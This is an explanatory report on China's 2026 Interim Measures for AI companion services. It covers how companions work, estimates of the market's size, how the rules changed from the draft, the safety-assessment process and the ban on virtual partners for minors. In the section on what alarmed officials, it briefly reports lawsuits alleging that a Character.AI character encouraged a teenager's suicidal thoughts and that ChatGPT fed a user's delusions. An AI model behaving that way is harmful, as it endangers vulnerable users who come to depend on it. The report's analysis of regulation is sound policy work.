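# China's 2026 Rules on AI Companions and the Relationships They Ended

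## AI companions in China before the rules

The Interim Measures for the Administration of AI-Based Anthropomorphic Interactive Services (the Measures) are China's first rules for AI companions, chatbot characters that users treat as friends, partners, relatives or confidants over many conversations. The Measures took effect on July 15, 2026. They bar companies from offering virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and from fostering emotional dependence in users of any age. Adults may still have AI partners, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, removed user-made characters from their main chatbots that summer, and many adults lost companions they had talked to for months or years.

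### Making a companion

A companion of this kind runs on a large language model, the same sort of program that powers ChatGPT. Its personality comes mostly from a persona, a written description of who the character is and how he or she talks. The app sends the persona to the model along with the user's messages, so that the replies come out in character.

For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. Some had picked one of the platform's ready-made personas, which had a fixed look and backstory and sometimes a professional actor's voice, while others had written their own. The settings pages in Xingye and Doubao, two popular Chinese apps, let users enter a description and a reference image, choose a voice, and decide how the character should address them. One woman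 gave her character the name and manner of a man who had turned her down, and wrote in the prompt that he did not like her. When she later asked the character whether she could be his girlfriend, he said no. Another interviewee recreated her ex-boyfriend, including his jealousy and swearing.

Users call customizing an AI character "kneading a person", after the myth of the goddess Nüwa, who made humans out of yellow clay. Pan and Mou (2026), in *AI "Zaizai" and "Character-Customizing" Practices*, followed users of Chinese social chatbots online for a year and found that users do much of the kneading after they leave the settings page, by guiding and reshaping the character in long conversations. They regard this as unpaid emotional work, which the companies exploit to train their models and keep their users.

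A language model does not by itself carry one conversation over into the next, so a companion app has to store past exchanges, or notes on them, and feed the relevant pieces back in. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of companions and virtual characters on Xingye, Doubao, Maoxiang and other products. One woman praised a character for asking whether the jasmine she had made last time had dried yet. But remembered details can be out of date. The same woman got an "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days before. Companions also forget. *Fast-food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about the AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, who described the chore of reminding him of things they had already told him. Neither study is large enough to show how often any of this happens.

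An AI companion that someone has used for two years consists of a persona, saved conversations, a particular model and a particular voice, nearly all of it stored on a company's servers. The user can retype the persona elsewhere, but the rest is much harder to move.

### Companion apps, chatbots and "agents"

The best-known products in China designed almost entirely for companionship are Xingye, from the AI company MiniMax, and Maoxiang, from ByteDance. Soul, a social and dating app for young people, added its AI boyfriend in September 2024, so users find it in the same app where they meet strangers.

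Doubao (ByteDance), Qwen (Alibaba) and Yuanbao (Tencent) are general chatbots for questions, writing and homework, but each also let people create or choose characters inside the app. Estimates of how many people used AI companions therefore depend on whether these apps are counted.

Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reported that Doubao had 26 million monthly users and over 8 million custom characters in May 2024. By June 2026 the app had 382 million monthly users, but nobody has published a newer count of characters, so the number of people who used a character is unknown.

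Some people grow attached to the assistant itself without using companion features. Many of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed had ChatGPT as a partner, and 21 of the 30 mentioned Lisa, a creator on the social platform Rednote (Xiaohongshu) whose posts about her romance with a ChatGPT persona drew more than ten million views from early 2024. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), which examined 110 companion platforms worldwide, concluded that attachments to general-purpose tools still outweigh those to purpose-built companions. Rules limited to companion products could therefore miss many of these relationships.

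The word "agent" also causes confusion. Chinese apps call a custom character a *zhinengti*, or "agent", but the AI industry also uses that word for software that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing code or making bookings. A separate policy covers agents of the second kind, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, explained it in May 2026 in a *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*. English-language coverage of the shutdowns repeated the ambiguity by using "agent" for characters that users talk to. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) referred to "user-created agents", and *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the big platforms were suspending their "AI agent features".

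### Who uses them, and for what

Researchers have studied romantic use most closely. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people, most of them women and 19 of them aged 18 to 24. Their AI relationships had lasted from one to 58 months, and ten participants also had a human partner. Lai and Cheon likewise describe women as the majority of people in AI romances in China, whereas research on the American app Replika has drawn mostly on men. The interview sample cannot establish the ratio of women to men, because Pang and colleagues recruited on Rednote, where roughly 70% of users are women.

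Others use the apps to recreate dead relatives. The woman who had cloned her crush also made a character of her late grandmother. At first it produced stock old people's advice about going to bed early. Then she typed that she hoped Grandma would always be healthy, and the reply left her crying in the middle of a street crossing. She could not later recall its wording.

Much of the use is more ordinary than that. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that she had turned to AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age (Fu, 2026, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*). She was not especially attached to it. A user in Tianjin told Sixth Tone that she fed her own fictional characters into Doubao to work out plots and dialogue. Children use companions as well, and coverage of the rules often cited a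 2025 survey in which more than a fifth of the minors surveyed said they only wanted to chat with AI.

### How big is the market?

The usual figures are 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) for 2025 and more than 120 billion yuan by 2027, with people aged 18 to 24 making up about 65 percent. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* traces the first figure to a state media outlet that cited "industry estimates", and the other two to a prediction in *China Youth Daily*. These are second-hand forecasts reported in the press, so they deserve little weight.

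The 50 billion figure may include more than AI companions. The commentator 栾, in *AI陪伴的“热”与“惑”* (roughly, "The heat and confusion of AI companionship"), gives the same sum as a forecast for China's "companionship economy", which traditionally consists of people paid to chat with, care for or travel with others. The two figures probably have the same origin, and if so, much of the "AI companion market" is not AI.

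Company accounts also suggest that the market is smaller than claimed. MiniMax, which makes Xingye and its overseas version Talkie, had revenue of $79.04 million in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). That figure covers all its products in every country and equals about 1 percent of the supposed Chinese market. MiniMax's prospectus shows an average of 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom about 1.77 million paid. These totals also include users of its video and audio tools.

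An industry report from D17 values the world AI companion market at $28.2 billion in 2024, but puts worldwide consumer spending on companion apps at around $120 million in 2025. App spending excludes toys, devices and advertising, so the business as a whole is larger than the second figure. The report attributes the spread among forecasts to differences in scope.

The 65 percent figure is no more reliable. *AI陪伴* (2025), a brief from the Chinese market research firm 头豹研究院, reports that 32.3 percent of 18-to-24-year-olds like interacting with chatbots, compared with about 27 percent in each older group. Liking chatbots is not the same as using a companion, so both statistics could be true, but such a small difference between age groups does not suggest that companion use is mainly a student pastime. Some of the brief's data also comes from the research institute of Soul, a company that sells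 an AI boyfriend. The evidence as a whole makes it plausible that young adults are heavy users, but the exact share is unknown.

### What alarmed officials

The Chinese state had encouraged the development of products like these. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) cite a 2017 national AI plan that called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and a 2025 State Council document that asked for faster development of "companion-type" applications. Regulators had meanwhile acted against individual companion apps, mainly over sexual content.

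Several deaths in the United States made the worry about dependence more concrete. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of romantic conversation with a character on Character.AI, an American companion app. His family sued the company in October 2024, and his mother alleged that the character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled, so no court ruled on that claim. OpenAI faces a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose family says ChatGPT played a part in his death. It faces another over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. The plaintiffs in that case say ChatGPT had fed his delusions.

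In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) report that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the Character.AI case, although China had seen no comparably publicized incident. They say this attention led to the inclusion of "addiction and dependence" on humanlike AI in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which an influential Chinese standards body released in September 2025, three months before the draft of the Measures. In *我们还是理性人吗？*, 辛, 沈 and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai treat the Setzer and Raine suits as landmarks that exposed predatory design, weak age protection and failed risk monitoring. Their report came out in July 2026, too late to have shaped the text of the Measures.

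It is less clear how much the American cases influenced the drafters. Outside analysts made the link. CGAIG's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites a CAC official who spoke in general terms about promoting the sound development and regulated application of these services.

Chinese regulators had also spent years trying to limit young people's time online. A 2021 order allows under-18s one hour of online gaming, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Schools restrict phones, and mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. Gaming companies enforce the limits through real-name verification, which checks a user's identity against a national ID or registered phone number. Children get around this by borrowing an adult's. The 2023 rules on generative AI included a vague call to prevent addiction,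 with no follow-up. Singer and Sheehan see the new rules as the first time China applied its anti-addiction measures to AI.

### Five bodies and an interim order

The CAC led the drafting, and four other bodies signed the final text with it: the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planner), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police), and the State Administration for Market Regulation. Their order covers AI that simulates a person to keep up an emotional relationship with the user.

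"Interim measures" (*zanxing banfa*) are binding rules, but not a statute. In China the national legislature passes laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations under them, and ministries issue rules, including the Measures, beneath both. The Measures are based on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and on a regulation protecting minors online, as shown in the Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They had to rely on these because China has no general AI statute, as the lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) noted about the draft in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*.

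"Interim" means that regulators expect to revise the rules, but it sets no expiry date. China's generative AI rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), carry the same label and have applied since August 2023. The fines reflect the rules' modest rank. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan where someone's life or health is harmed. For a company of ByteDance's size, the regulators' power to halt a service is a larger threat than the fines.

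The Measures went from draft to force in under seven months:

- **December 27, 2025:** the CAC published the draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), and invited comments by email or post.
- **January 25, 2026:** the comment period closed.
- **April 10, 2026:** the five bodies issued the final text as their joint Order No. 21.
- **July 15, 2026:** the Measures took effect.

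## The text of the Measures and how it changed from the draft

The Measures have 32 articles, as the draft did, and keep much of its wording. The biggest changes are in Article 2, which defines which services the rules cover, and in several duties that would have been expensive for companies, such as having a human take over the chat when a user talks about suicide.

Article 1 gives the purpose only in general terms: healthy development, national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, was more specific in an official commentary on the draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a newsletter article with an English translation of the draft, summarizes his commentary. Li listed the aims as protecting human dignity,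 preventing addiction and dependence, and protecting life and safety. He also named the lawsuits against Character.AI and the penalties that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Replika. The American cases were therefore part of the official argument for the rules, though this does not show that they shaped the wording.

### Who and what Article 2 covers

Article 2 applies to a service only if a company uses AI and offers the service to the public in mainland China. The service must also simulate a natural person's personality, patterns of thinking and style of communication, and involve sustained emotional interaction. It can use text, images, audio or video. Article 2 gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples.

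The word "public" probably excludes tools that a company builds for its own staff, as Latham & Watkins notes, and research systems. Geopolitechs read the draft as also excluding products for users overseas. If the final text does too, the Measures do not apply to Talkie, MiniMax's overseas app.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover services offered from abroad, which matters to anyone whose partner is a ChatGPT persona. 贾 and 龙, writing about the draft, pointed out that it did not limit providers to Chinese companies and that its wording could cover a company serving mainland users from abroad. Latham & Watkins thinks the final Measures probably do not reach offshore providers because, unlike the 2023 generative AI rules, they do not expressly mention foreign providers. The phrase about the public in mainland China barely changed between the two texts, so the two firms are reading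 nearly the same words differently. Other articles of the Measures favor the narrower reading. For instance, a provider files its safety assessment with the regulator in its own province, and a company based abroad has no home province in China.

The draft referred to "human" traits, while the final text uses "natural person", the legal term for an individual. This probably changes nothing for a companion with a human persona, but it could matter for virtual pets. Geopolitechs thought the draft might cover a virtual pet if it offered continuing emotional interaction, but a toy that behaves like a dog does not simulate a natural person.

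The most important addition is the word "sustained". The draft covered any "emotional interaction", which Geopolitechs considered more a description than a defined legal term. It was unclear, for example, whether an ordinary text chatbot qualified. Under the final wording, one sympathetic reply from a customer-service bot presumably doesn't qualify. But Article 2 doesn't specify a number of messages, sessions or days, so "sustained" could include a single long evening of conversation or require a relationship lasting months.

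It is also unclear whether the Measures cover a service because of how it is designed or how people use it. Someone who confides in Doubao's ordinary assistant every night for a year has had a sustained emotional interaction in the ordinary sense, even if ByteDance designed the assistant for homework and recipes. Article 2 describes the service a company provides, which suggests that coverage should depend on design. A regulator could argue otherwise if the company knew about such users and encouraged them.

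The final text also lists services to which the Measures do not apply: intelligent customer service, knowledge questions and answers, work assistants, study and education, and scientific research. Xinhua described these as task-oriented applications that the rules exclude, which makes the exclusion sound broader than it is. シティユーワ法律事務所's translation of the full text excludes these services only where they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. Services without such interaction already fall outside the definition, so the list adds no exclusions, but it gives useful examples of ordinary products that regulators do not intend to cover. A homework app that offers pupils sustained emotional interaction is not exempt just because it is for study.

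Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao are general chatbots, and their owners could argue that the Measures do not apply to them because they are mostly work tools. That argument is much harder to make while the same apps offer custom characters that people talk to for months.

### Telling a tutor from a companion

董 and 汪, the legal scholars who traced official support for companion AI, think "emotional interaction" is still too abstract for regulators to apply. They worry that a wide reading would put low-risk services under strict rules, raise companies' costs and draw regulators' attention away from the products that do cause dependence. They suggest looking at four features of a service:

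- It keeps up a continuing exchange with the same user over many rounds, where a task tool would give a one-off answer.
- It adapts its replies to what it knows of that user's history or preferences.
- Its replies go beyond the task, into soothing the user, keeping up the relationship or providing company.
- Its main function is to build or strengthen something like a human relationship, and not to get a particular job done.

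A service need not have all four. 董 and 汪 do not specify how many are enough, or which should weigh most.

A romantic companion on Xingye or Maoxiang has all four of these features, but a homework tutor can be harder to classify. Suppose a tutor works with the same girl all year and remembers that she struggles with fractions. It has a continuing exchange with her and adapts to her, but few people would call it a companion as long as it sticks to fractions. Then it comforts her after a bad exam and asks the next morning whether she feels better. A good teacher might do the same, and the app's purpose is still to teach arithmetic. But it now has three of the four features, and the test doesn't settle whether it is a companion.

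A writing assistant that polishes reports and remembers its user's style falls outside the Measures on almost any reading. The woman in Tianjin who used Doubao to develop her fictional characters is a harder case. Her exchanges with them may well have been emotional, as fiction usually is, and another user could have set up the same character as a boyfriend. The four features describe the service, and ByteDance would have been providing the same service to both users.

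Any modern chatbot with a memory keeps up a continuing exchange and adapts to its user, so in practice whether a service is covered depends almost entirely on its emotional tone and purpose. 董 and 汪 propose rewriting Article 2 around purpose. Their version would cover services whose main function or characteristic is to establish, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship with a particular user. The typical cases it lists are AI pets and virtual companions, virtual idols that form lasting bonds with fans, emotional support that is not medical treatment, and products that simulate relatives, colleagues, or teachers and students.

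Their exclusions are firmer than the ones now in force. They would exclude customer service, government enquiries and the explanation of schoolwork based on the task alone, with no condition about emotional interaction. They would also exclude systems in research or testing that the public cannot use, and video game characters whose conversation stays on the game and away from subjects such as mental health and self-harm.

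This would be clearer than the present text, but some of the same difficulty would remain. A tutoring app with a character called "Teacher Li" would fall under both the covered services and the exclusions, because it simulates a teacher's relationship with a student and also explains schoolwork. A test of main function would probably also exclude general assistants, although many of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed had developed romantic feelings for ChatGPT.

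Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 2 lacks. Lv (2026) reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* on July 6, nine days before the Measures took effect, that the authorities had not yet released specific standards or implementation plans and that developers were unsure how to comply. ByteDance and Alibaba had by then announced that they would remove their custom characters, citing this uncertainty. Article 3 commits regulators to treating services differently according to type and level of risk. 董 and 汪 complain that the remaining articles do too little to specify how, and without defined risk levels a company cannot know whether its mildly friendly assistant belongs with the riskiest products or the safest.

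### What changed between December and April

The table sets the two texts side by side.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products and services with "emotional interaction" | Services with "sustained emotional interaction" |
| Task-oriented services | No exclusion | Outside, if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction |
| A user in a suicidal crisis | A human operator takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
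| Contact details at registration | Providers ask minors and older users for a guardian and an emergency contact | Providers ask users for their age and a guardian or emergency contact |
| Using chats to train models | Needs separate consent for any chat data | Needs separate consent only for chat data that is sensitive personal information |
| Origin of training data | Lawful and traceable, in line with socialist core values and "excellent traditional Chinese culture" | Lawful, in line with socialist core values |
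| A provider finds a major safety risk | It restricts the service, keeps records and reports to the authorities | It restricts the service and keeps records |
| Issuing bodies | The CAC alone | The CAC and four other bodies |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan where someone's life or health suffers harm |

The draft required a human operator to take over whenever a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. Companies would have needed trained people on call day and night, and a great many of them for an app of Doubao's size. The final text lets providers decide what form the help takes, so an automated message offering help, together with a call to the user's emergency contact, might now be enough.

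To make that call, the provider needs a phone number. Article 12 requires companies to enter into a service agreement with users and to ask for "necessary information", including age and a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had required these contacts only from minors and older people. On its plain wording, the final text goes further, so an adult who started using an AI boyfriend because she had nobody to talk to may have to provide an emergency contact, although the word "necessary" leaves some room for argument. 董 and 汪 want the Measures to require contacts from minors, older people and users with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems, which would make little sense if they thought Article 12 already required one from everybody.

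The change on training data probably matters most to the companies' business. Developers use real conversations to improve their models, and Geopolitechs reports that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China do this by default and let users opt out. The draft would have required companies to first get "separate consent", meaning that a user agrees to this particular use of the data, apart from the general terms of service. Geopolitechs expected so few users to agree that companies could hardly obtain the data.

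Article 16 of the final text keeps the consent requirement only for conversations that count as sensitive personal information. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, that category includes health, religious belief, financial accounts and anything about a child under 14. As far as the Measures are concerned, a company can therefore keep training on other conversations by default. This helps companion apps less than general chatbots, because people mention illnesses and debts to their companions during everyday conversation. Before training on these chats, the company has to separate out the sensitive passages or ask for consent.

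The drafters also dropped the requirement that training data reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture", which Geopolitechs had doubted companies could turn into concrete compliance measures. They removed the requirement that sources be traceable, which would have been difficult to meet for any company whose model was trained on billions of web pages.

Elsewhere the final text is friendlier to the industry in tone. Article 6 of the draft encouraged companies to expand into cultural communication and companionship for the elderly once they had fully demonstrated that their services were safe and reliable. The final version calls only for orderly expansion, and adds childcare and support for particular groups to the list. It also promises state support for research on algorithms and chips. Article 3 has a new line giving development the same weight as security. The ban on simulating relatives,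 which protected older users in the draft, now protects minors.

In February, Singer and Sheehan had warned that the draft could place significant new compliance burdens on the makers of companions and chatbots. The final text removed several of the heaviest burdens but made enforcement tougher. The police ministry and the market regulator signed the rules, and regulators gained the power to fine companies and to make them stop registering new users.

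### From launch to penalty

Article 9 makes a company that runs an anthropomorphic interactive service responsible for its safety. Before it has any users, the company must set up internal systems for auditing its algorithms, reviewing the ethics of its technology, managing content, securing networks and data, and responding to emergencies. It must also have content-management tools and staff suited to the service's type, size and kind of users. Article 9 gives no ratios, so each company has to judge for itself how many content-management staff it needs.

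Article 11 covers training data. A provider that trains or fine-tunes a model has to use data from lawful sources, clean and label it, protect it from leaks and tampering, and check it regularly. The provider should also make the data more varied and the model's output safer with methods such as negative sampling, which uses examples of bad output, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad output. If the provider uses synthetic (computer-generated) data to train the model or improve its key abilities, it has to assess the safety of that data too.

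Then comes the safety assessment. The company evaluates its own service and sends the report to the provincial branch of the CAC, which shares the information with other departments. Article 22 requires an assessment in five situations:

1. The company launches an anthropomorphic interactive service, or adds related functions.
2. New technology or a new application changes the service in a major way.
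3. The service has at least 1 million registered users or at least 100,000 monthly active users.
4. There are safety risks that could affect national security, the public interest or similar concerns.
5. The CAC and other departments have specified some further situation.

Provincial and national regulators can also order an assessment by notifying the company. The trigger for safety risks was broader in the draft, where it also covered risks to individuals' lawful rights and a simple lack of security measures. Under the final text, a service that harmed a few users without affecting the public interest might not need a new assessment until a regulator ordered one.

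Article 23 lists the eight things on which the assessment has to concentrate:

- the safety measures that the company has set up
- how it processes training data
- how it recognizes users in extreme situations, responds and intervenes
- how many users it has, how long they spend on the service and how old they are
- its online protections for minors, older people and similar groups
- how it handles complaints and reports from users and the public
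- what it has done about major safety problems that it discovered or that the authorities raised
- other matters that deserve particular attention

This list does not name emotional dependence. The draft had required companies to assess how they carried out Articles 8 to 20, which included the duties on dependence. A careful company would still cover the subject under safety measures, because Article 10 counts warnings about excessive dependence among the safety capabilities a provider must have. But another company could report how many hours its users spend in the app, leave out whether any have stopped seeing their friends, and plausibly claim to have covered all eight points.

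The company also files its algorithm with the CAC under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, updates the filing when something relevant changes, and cancels it when the service ends. The CAC checks these filings every year. Latham & Watkins advises companies with existing filings to consider whether companion features require an update.

Under Article 25, app stores must also verify that an app has its safety assessment and filing, and they must refuse, flag, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. Sources differ on when the assessment is due. Latham & Watkins writes that providers must complete it before they launch a service, while the text in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation requires one when they launch it. The difference hardly matters for an app that depends on a store, because a store that follows Article 25 will check for the assessment before it lists the app. A service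 that runs only on a website doesn't go through this check.

Once an app is running, the provincial CAC branch reviews the app's assessment report on paper every year and checks the facts. If the company has not carried out the assessment properly, the branch must set a deadline for a new one, and it can inspect the premises if it thinks this necessary. A company that finds a major safety risk must act without waiting for the regulator, for example by restricting functions or cutting off service to users, and must keep records of what it did. Article 28 encourages but does not require providers to test new products in a government-backed "sandbox", a controlled setting for trials.

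If regulators find a fairly serious safety risk, or an incident has happened, they can summon the company's legal representative or the person in charge. This is a common tool of Chinese regulation, known as *yuetan*. The company then has to fix the problem.

Article 30 sets out the penalties. If another law or administrative regulation already punishes what the company did, regulators apply it. Some of these laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law, allow far larger fines than the Measures do. If no such law or regulation applies, regulators issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem by a deadline. In the meantime, they can make it stop registering new users.

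If the company refuses, or the case is serious, regulators order it to stop the service and may also impose the smaller of the two fines. According to シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, they must impose the larger fine if the violation endangered someone's life or health and harm resulted.

### An app with 120,000 monthly users

Suppose a startup in Hangzhou releases an app with AI partners for adults in September 2026. The startup assesses the service, sends the assessment report to the CAC's branch in Zhejiang province and files its algorithm. The app stores check the report and the filing, then list the app.

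By March 2027 the app has 400,000 registered users, of whom 120,000 use it each month. The startup has to carry out another assessment because it has passed the threshold of 100,000 monthly users, even though it is well below the alternative threshold of 1 million registered users. This time it can describe its users' actual ages and hours. Article 22 does not specify how many days the startup has to do this, or whether it must repeat the assessment at 200,000 monthly users, or at 2 million. If the startup adds voice calls in the summer, it probably needs another assessment, since calls are a new function.

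If the startup skips the March assessment, the Zhejiang branch notices during its yearly review and sets a deadline, perhaps after a visit to the office. If the startup still does nothing, it faces a warning and possibly a freeze on new registrations, then an order to close the service, with a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. As with ByteDance, closure is the bigger threat, because even the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, which applies when a user is harmed, is less than 2 yuan per monthly user.

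The Measures have no transition period for apps released before they took effect on July 15, 2026. If the startup had released the same app in 2024 and reached 120,000 monthly users before that date, it would have met the user threshold on the day the rules took effect. If the app had 60,000 monthly users and no new features, the startup could argue that none of the five situations applied and operate without an assessment until the app grew or changed. An app store that requires proof of an assessment might not accept that argument.

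Article 22 also does not specify whether to count users of the companion feature or of the whole app. This makes no difference to the Hangzhou startup, whose app offers only a companion, but it could matter to the owner of a music app with 150,000 monthly users, only 2,000 of whom talk to its virtual singer.

### Rented models and vulnerable adults

Like the startup, many companion apps may run on another company's language model. The draft defined a provider as any organization or individual that uses AI to provide anthropomorphic interactive services. 董 and 汪 found this vague, because "providing" might or might not include supplying the underlying model to someone else's app. The final text does not define "provider". Yet Article 11 gives providers duties concerning training data, which often only the company that trained the model has seen. Our Hangzhou startup would have to report on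 its handling of training data while knowing little about what went into the model it rents.

董 and 汪 would divide the duties between "direct providers", who run the app, and "indirect providers", who supply the model, the interface or other key technology. Direct providers would have the main duty to protect users, because they control the app's design and earn money from the time users spend on it. An indirect provider that offers a general model and does not know that a customer is building AI girlfriends would be responsible only for lawful training and basic security. If it knew, or should have known, and kept supplying the model without reasonable limits, it would be liable to the extent of its fault. Indirect providers would also have to forbid emotional manipulation in their terms of service, watch for signs of misuse, and restrict or cut off a customer whose app had become clearly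 dangerous.

That seems a sensible division, though "should have known" would cause its own arguments. A supplier that inspected the traffic could often see from the personas what its customer was building, but it would also be reading some of people's most private conversations.

The scholars also object that the Measures have special rules for minors and older people but treat everyone else as an ordinary adult. 董 and 汪 contrast this with China's Civil Code, under which mental condition as well as age determines whether a person can make legally binding decisions. A 30-year-old with severe depression or delusions may be in more danger from a flattering companion than a healthy 70-year-old. The scholars would have companies assess users before switching on features such as a custom romantic partner, much as financial firms check whether an investment suits a client. Users at higher risk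 would get time limits, stronger warnings or fewer features, and could challenge the result and ask for human review.

董 and 汪 themselves raise the obvious objection, which is privacy. To protect people with mental health problems, a company would first have to identify them, and it would then hold a mental health risk rating for every user who wanted a romantic AI companion. They would forbid companies to use these ratings for advertising profiles or pricing and, in principle, to exclude anyone because of them. But they would allow a company to suspend the most immersive features for a high-risk user who has nobody to look after them, so the loneliest users could be among the first to lose a companion.

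## The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors

Age is the only kind of vulnerability the Measures cover in detail, mostly in Article 14. The article protects everyone under 18, the age of adulthood in China, and sets a second threshold at age 14.

### What Article 14 requires

The article begins by prohibiting providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation. Parents cannot waive the ban, so an app may not give a 17-year-old an AI boyfriend even with her mother's consent.

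The Measures list partners and relatives only as examples of intimate relationships and do not define "intimate". Companies can probably still offer minors a virtual friend, because the next sentence of the Measures sets conditions for "other" anthropomorphic interactive services, all of which by definition involve sustained emotional interaction. Some characters are harder to classify. Chinese teenagers often call a slightly older girl "big sister" even though she is not a relative, and a friend can become a boyfriend over a month of chat. Because users shape much of a character through conversation, a company that removes "boyfriend" from its menu may still be providing virtual boyfriends unless it also gets the model to refuse the role.

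A company needs a parent's or guardian's consent to provide these other services to a child under 14. Article 17 requires the same consent before a company processes the child's personal information, which a companion app can hardly avoid doing. Companies must also audit how they handle minors' data, or hire a specialist firm to do it.

Every provider must build a minor mode, apparently even if its app is meant only for adults. The settings must include a switch into the mode, regular reminders of reality (presumably messages that the character is a machine) and time limits. Article 14 does not specify a number of hours, unlike the 2021 order on gaming. Guardians must be able to receive alerts about safety risks, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. "Overview" suggests less than a full transcript, but it could range from weekly hours to a list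 of characters and topics.

These rules depend on companies knowing which users are minors. Article 14 requires companies to take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting users' privacy and personal information, but lets them choose the method. Once a company identifies a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other steps under state rules, and give the user a way to appeal.

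Article 8 separately limits what the characters say. China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) describes this limit as a ban on content that might lead children into unsafe behavior, provoke extreme emotions or teach them bad habits.

### Users aged 13, 16 and 19

| | Aged 13 | Aged 16 | Aged 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI boyfriend or girlfriend | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual mother, or a recreated late grandmother | No | No | Yes |
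| A character who is a friend | With a guardian's consent | Yes | Yes |
| Guardian's consent to process personal information | Required | Not required by the Measures | Not required |
| Minor mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guardian can block a character | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose all three want to talk every night to the same character, a cheerful detective. The 13-year-old needs her father's permission before she starts. Article 14 doesn't require his permission for a homework helper that only explains fractions, because the Measures don't cover that kind of service.

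The 16-year-old can start talking to the detective without asking anyone. But once the app identifies her as a minor, her father can see how much she uses it and can end the friendship by blocking the detective. If she asks the detective to be her boyfriend, the app has to refuse until she turns 18.

The 19-year-old can have the detective as a friend, a boyfriend or a brother, but proving her age is difficult. If the app classifies her as a minor because she complains about exams, she has to appeal, and the obvious evidence is her national ID.

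### From a parent's permission to a ban

According to Geopolitechs' translation, the draft would have let companies offer minors emotional companionship, with no exception for romance, if a guardian explicitly agreed. The final text bans virtual partners and relatives for all minors, but it lets users aged 14 to 17 have other kinds of virtual companions without a guardian's consent.

The drafters loosened some of the controls too. Risk alerts to guardians no longer have to arrive in "real time". The draft required companies to switch anyone they suspected of being a minor into minor mode, whereas the final text refers to users they have identified as minors. The draft also let guardians ask a company to delete a child's conversations. Article 16 of the final text gives users the right to copy and delete their chats but does not mention guardians, although a parent may still have such a right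 under China's general data protection rules.

For older people, by contrast, the final rules dropped a restriction. The draft had barred services from simulating an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user. Article 15 of the final text instead asks companies to guide older people in healthy use, display risks prominently, and respond promptly to questions and requests for help.

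*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes the sort of user the drafters may have had in mind. Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, asks her smart speaker about the weather and the AI on her phone about her diabetes and her clivia's yellowing leaves. She likes that the AI never gets impatient when she forgets and asks again. Nothing in her account suggests that she wants it to pretend to be her daughter, though the final rules would allow that.

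Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults are both more prone to becoming attached to AI because it is always available, patient and compliant. This shared vulnerability does not explain why the ban moved from the old to the young. A likelier explanation is that officials want AI companionship for the elderly to grow, as Article 6 shows, and see children as still learning how relationships work.

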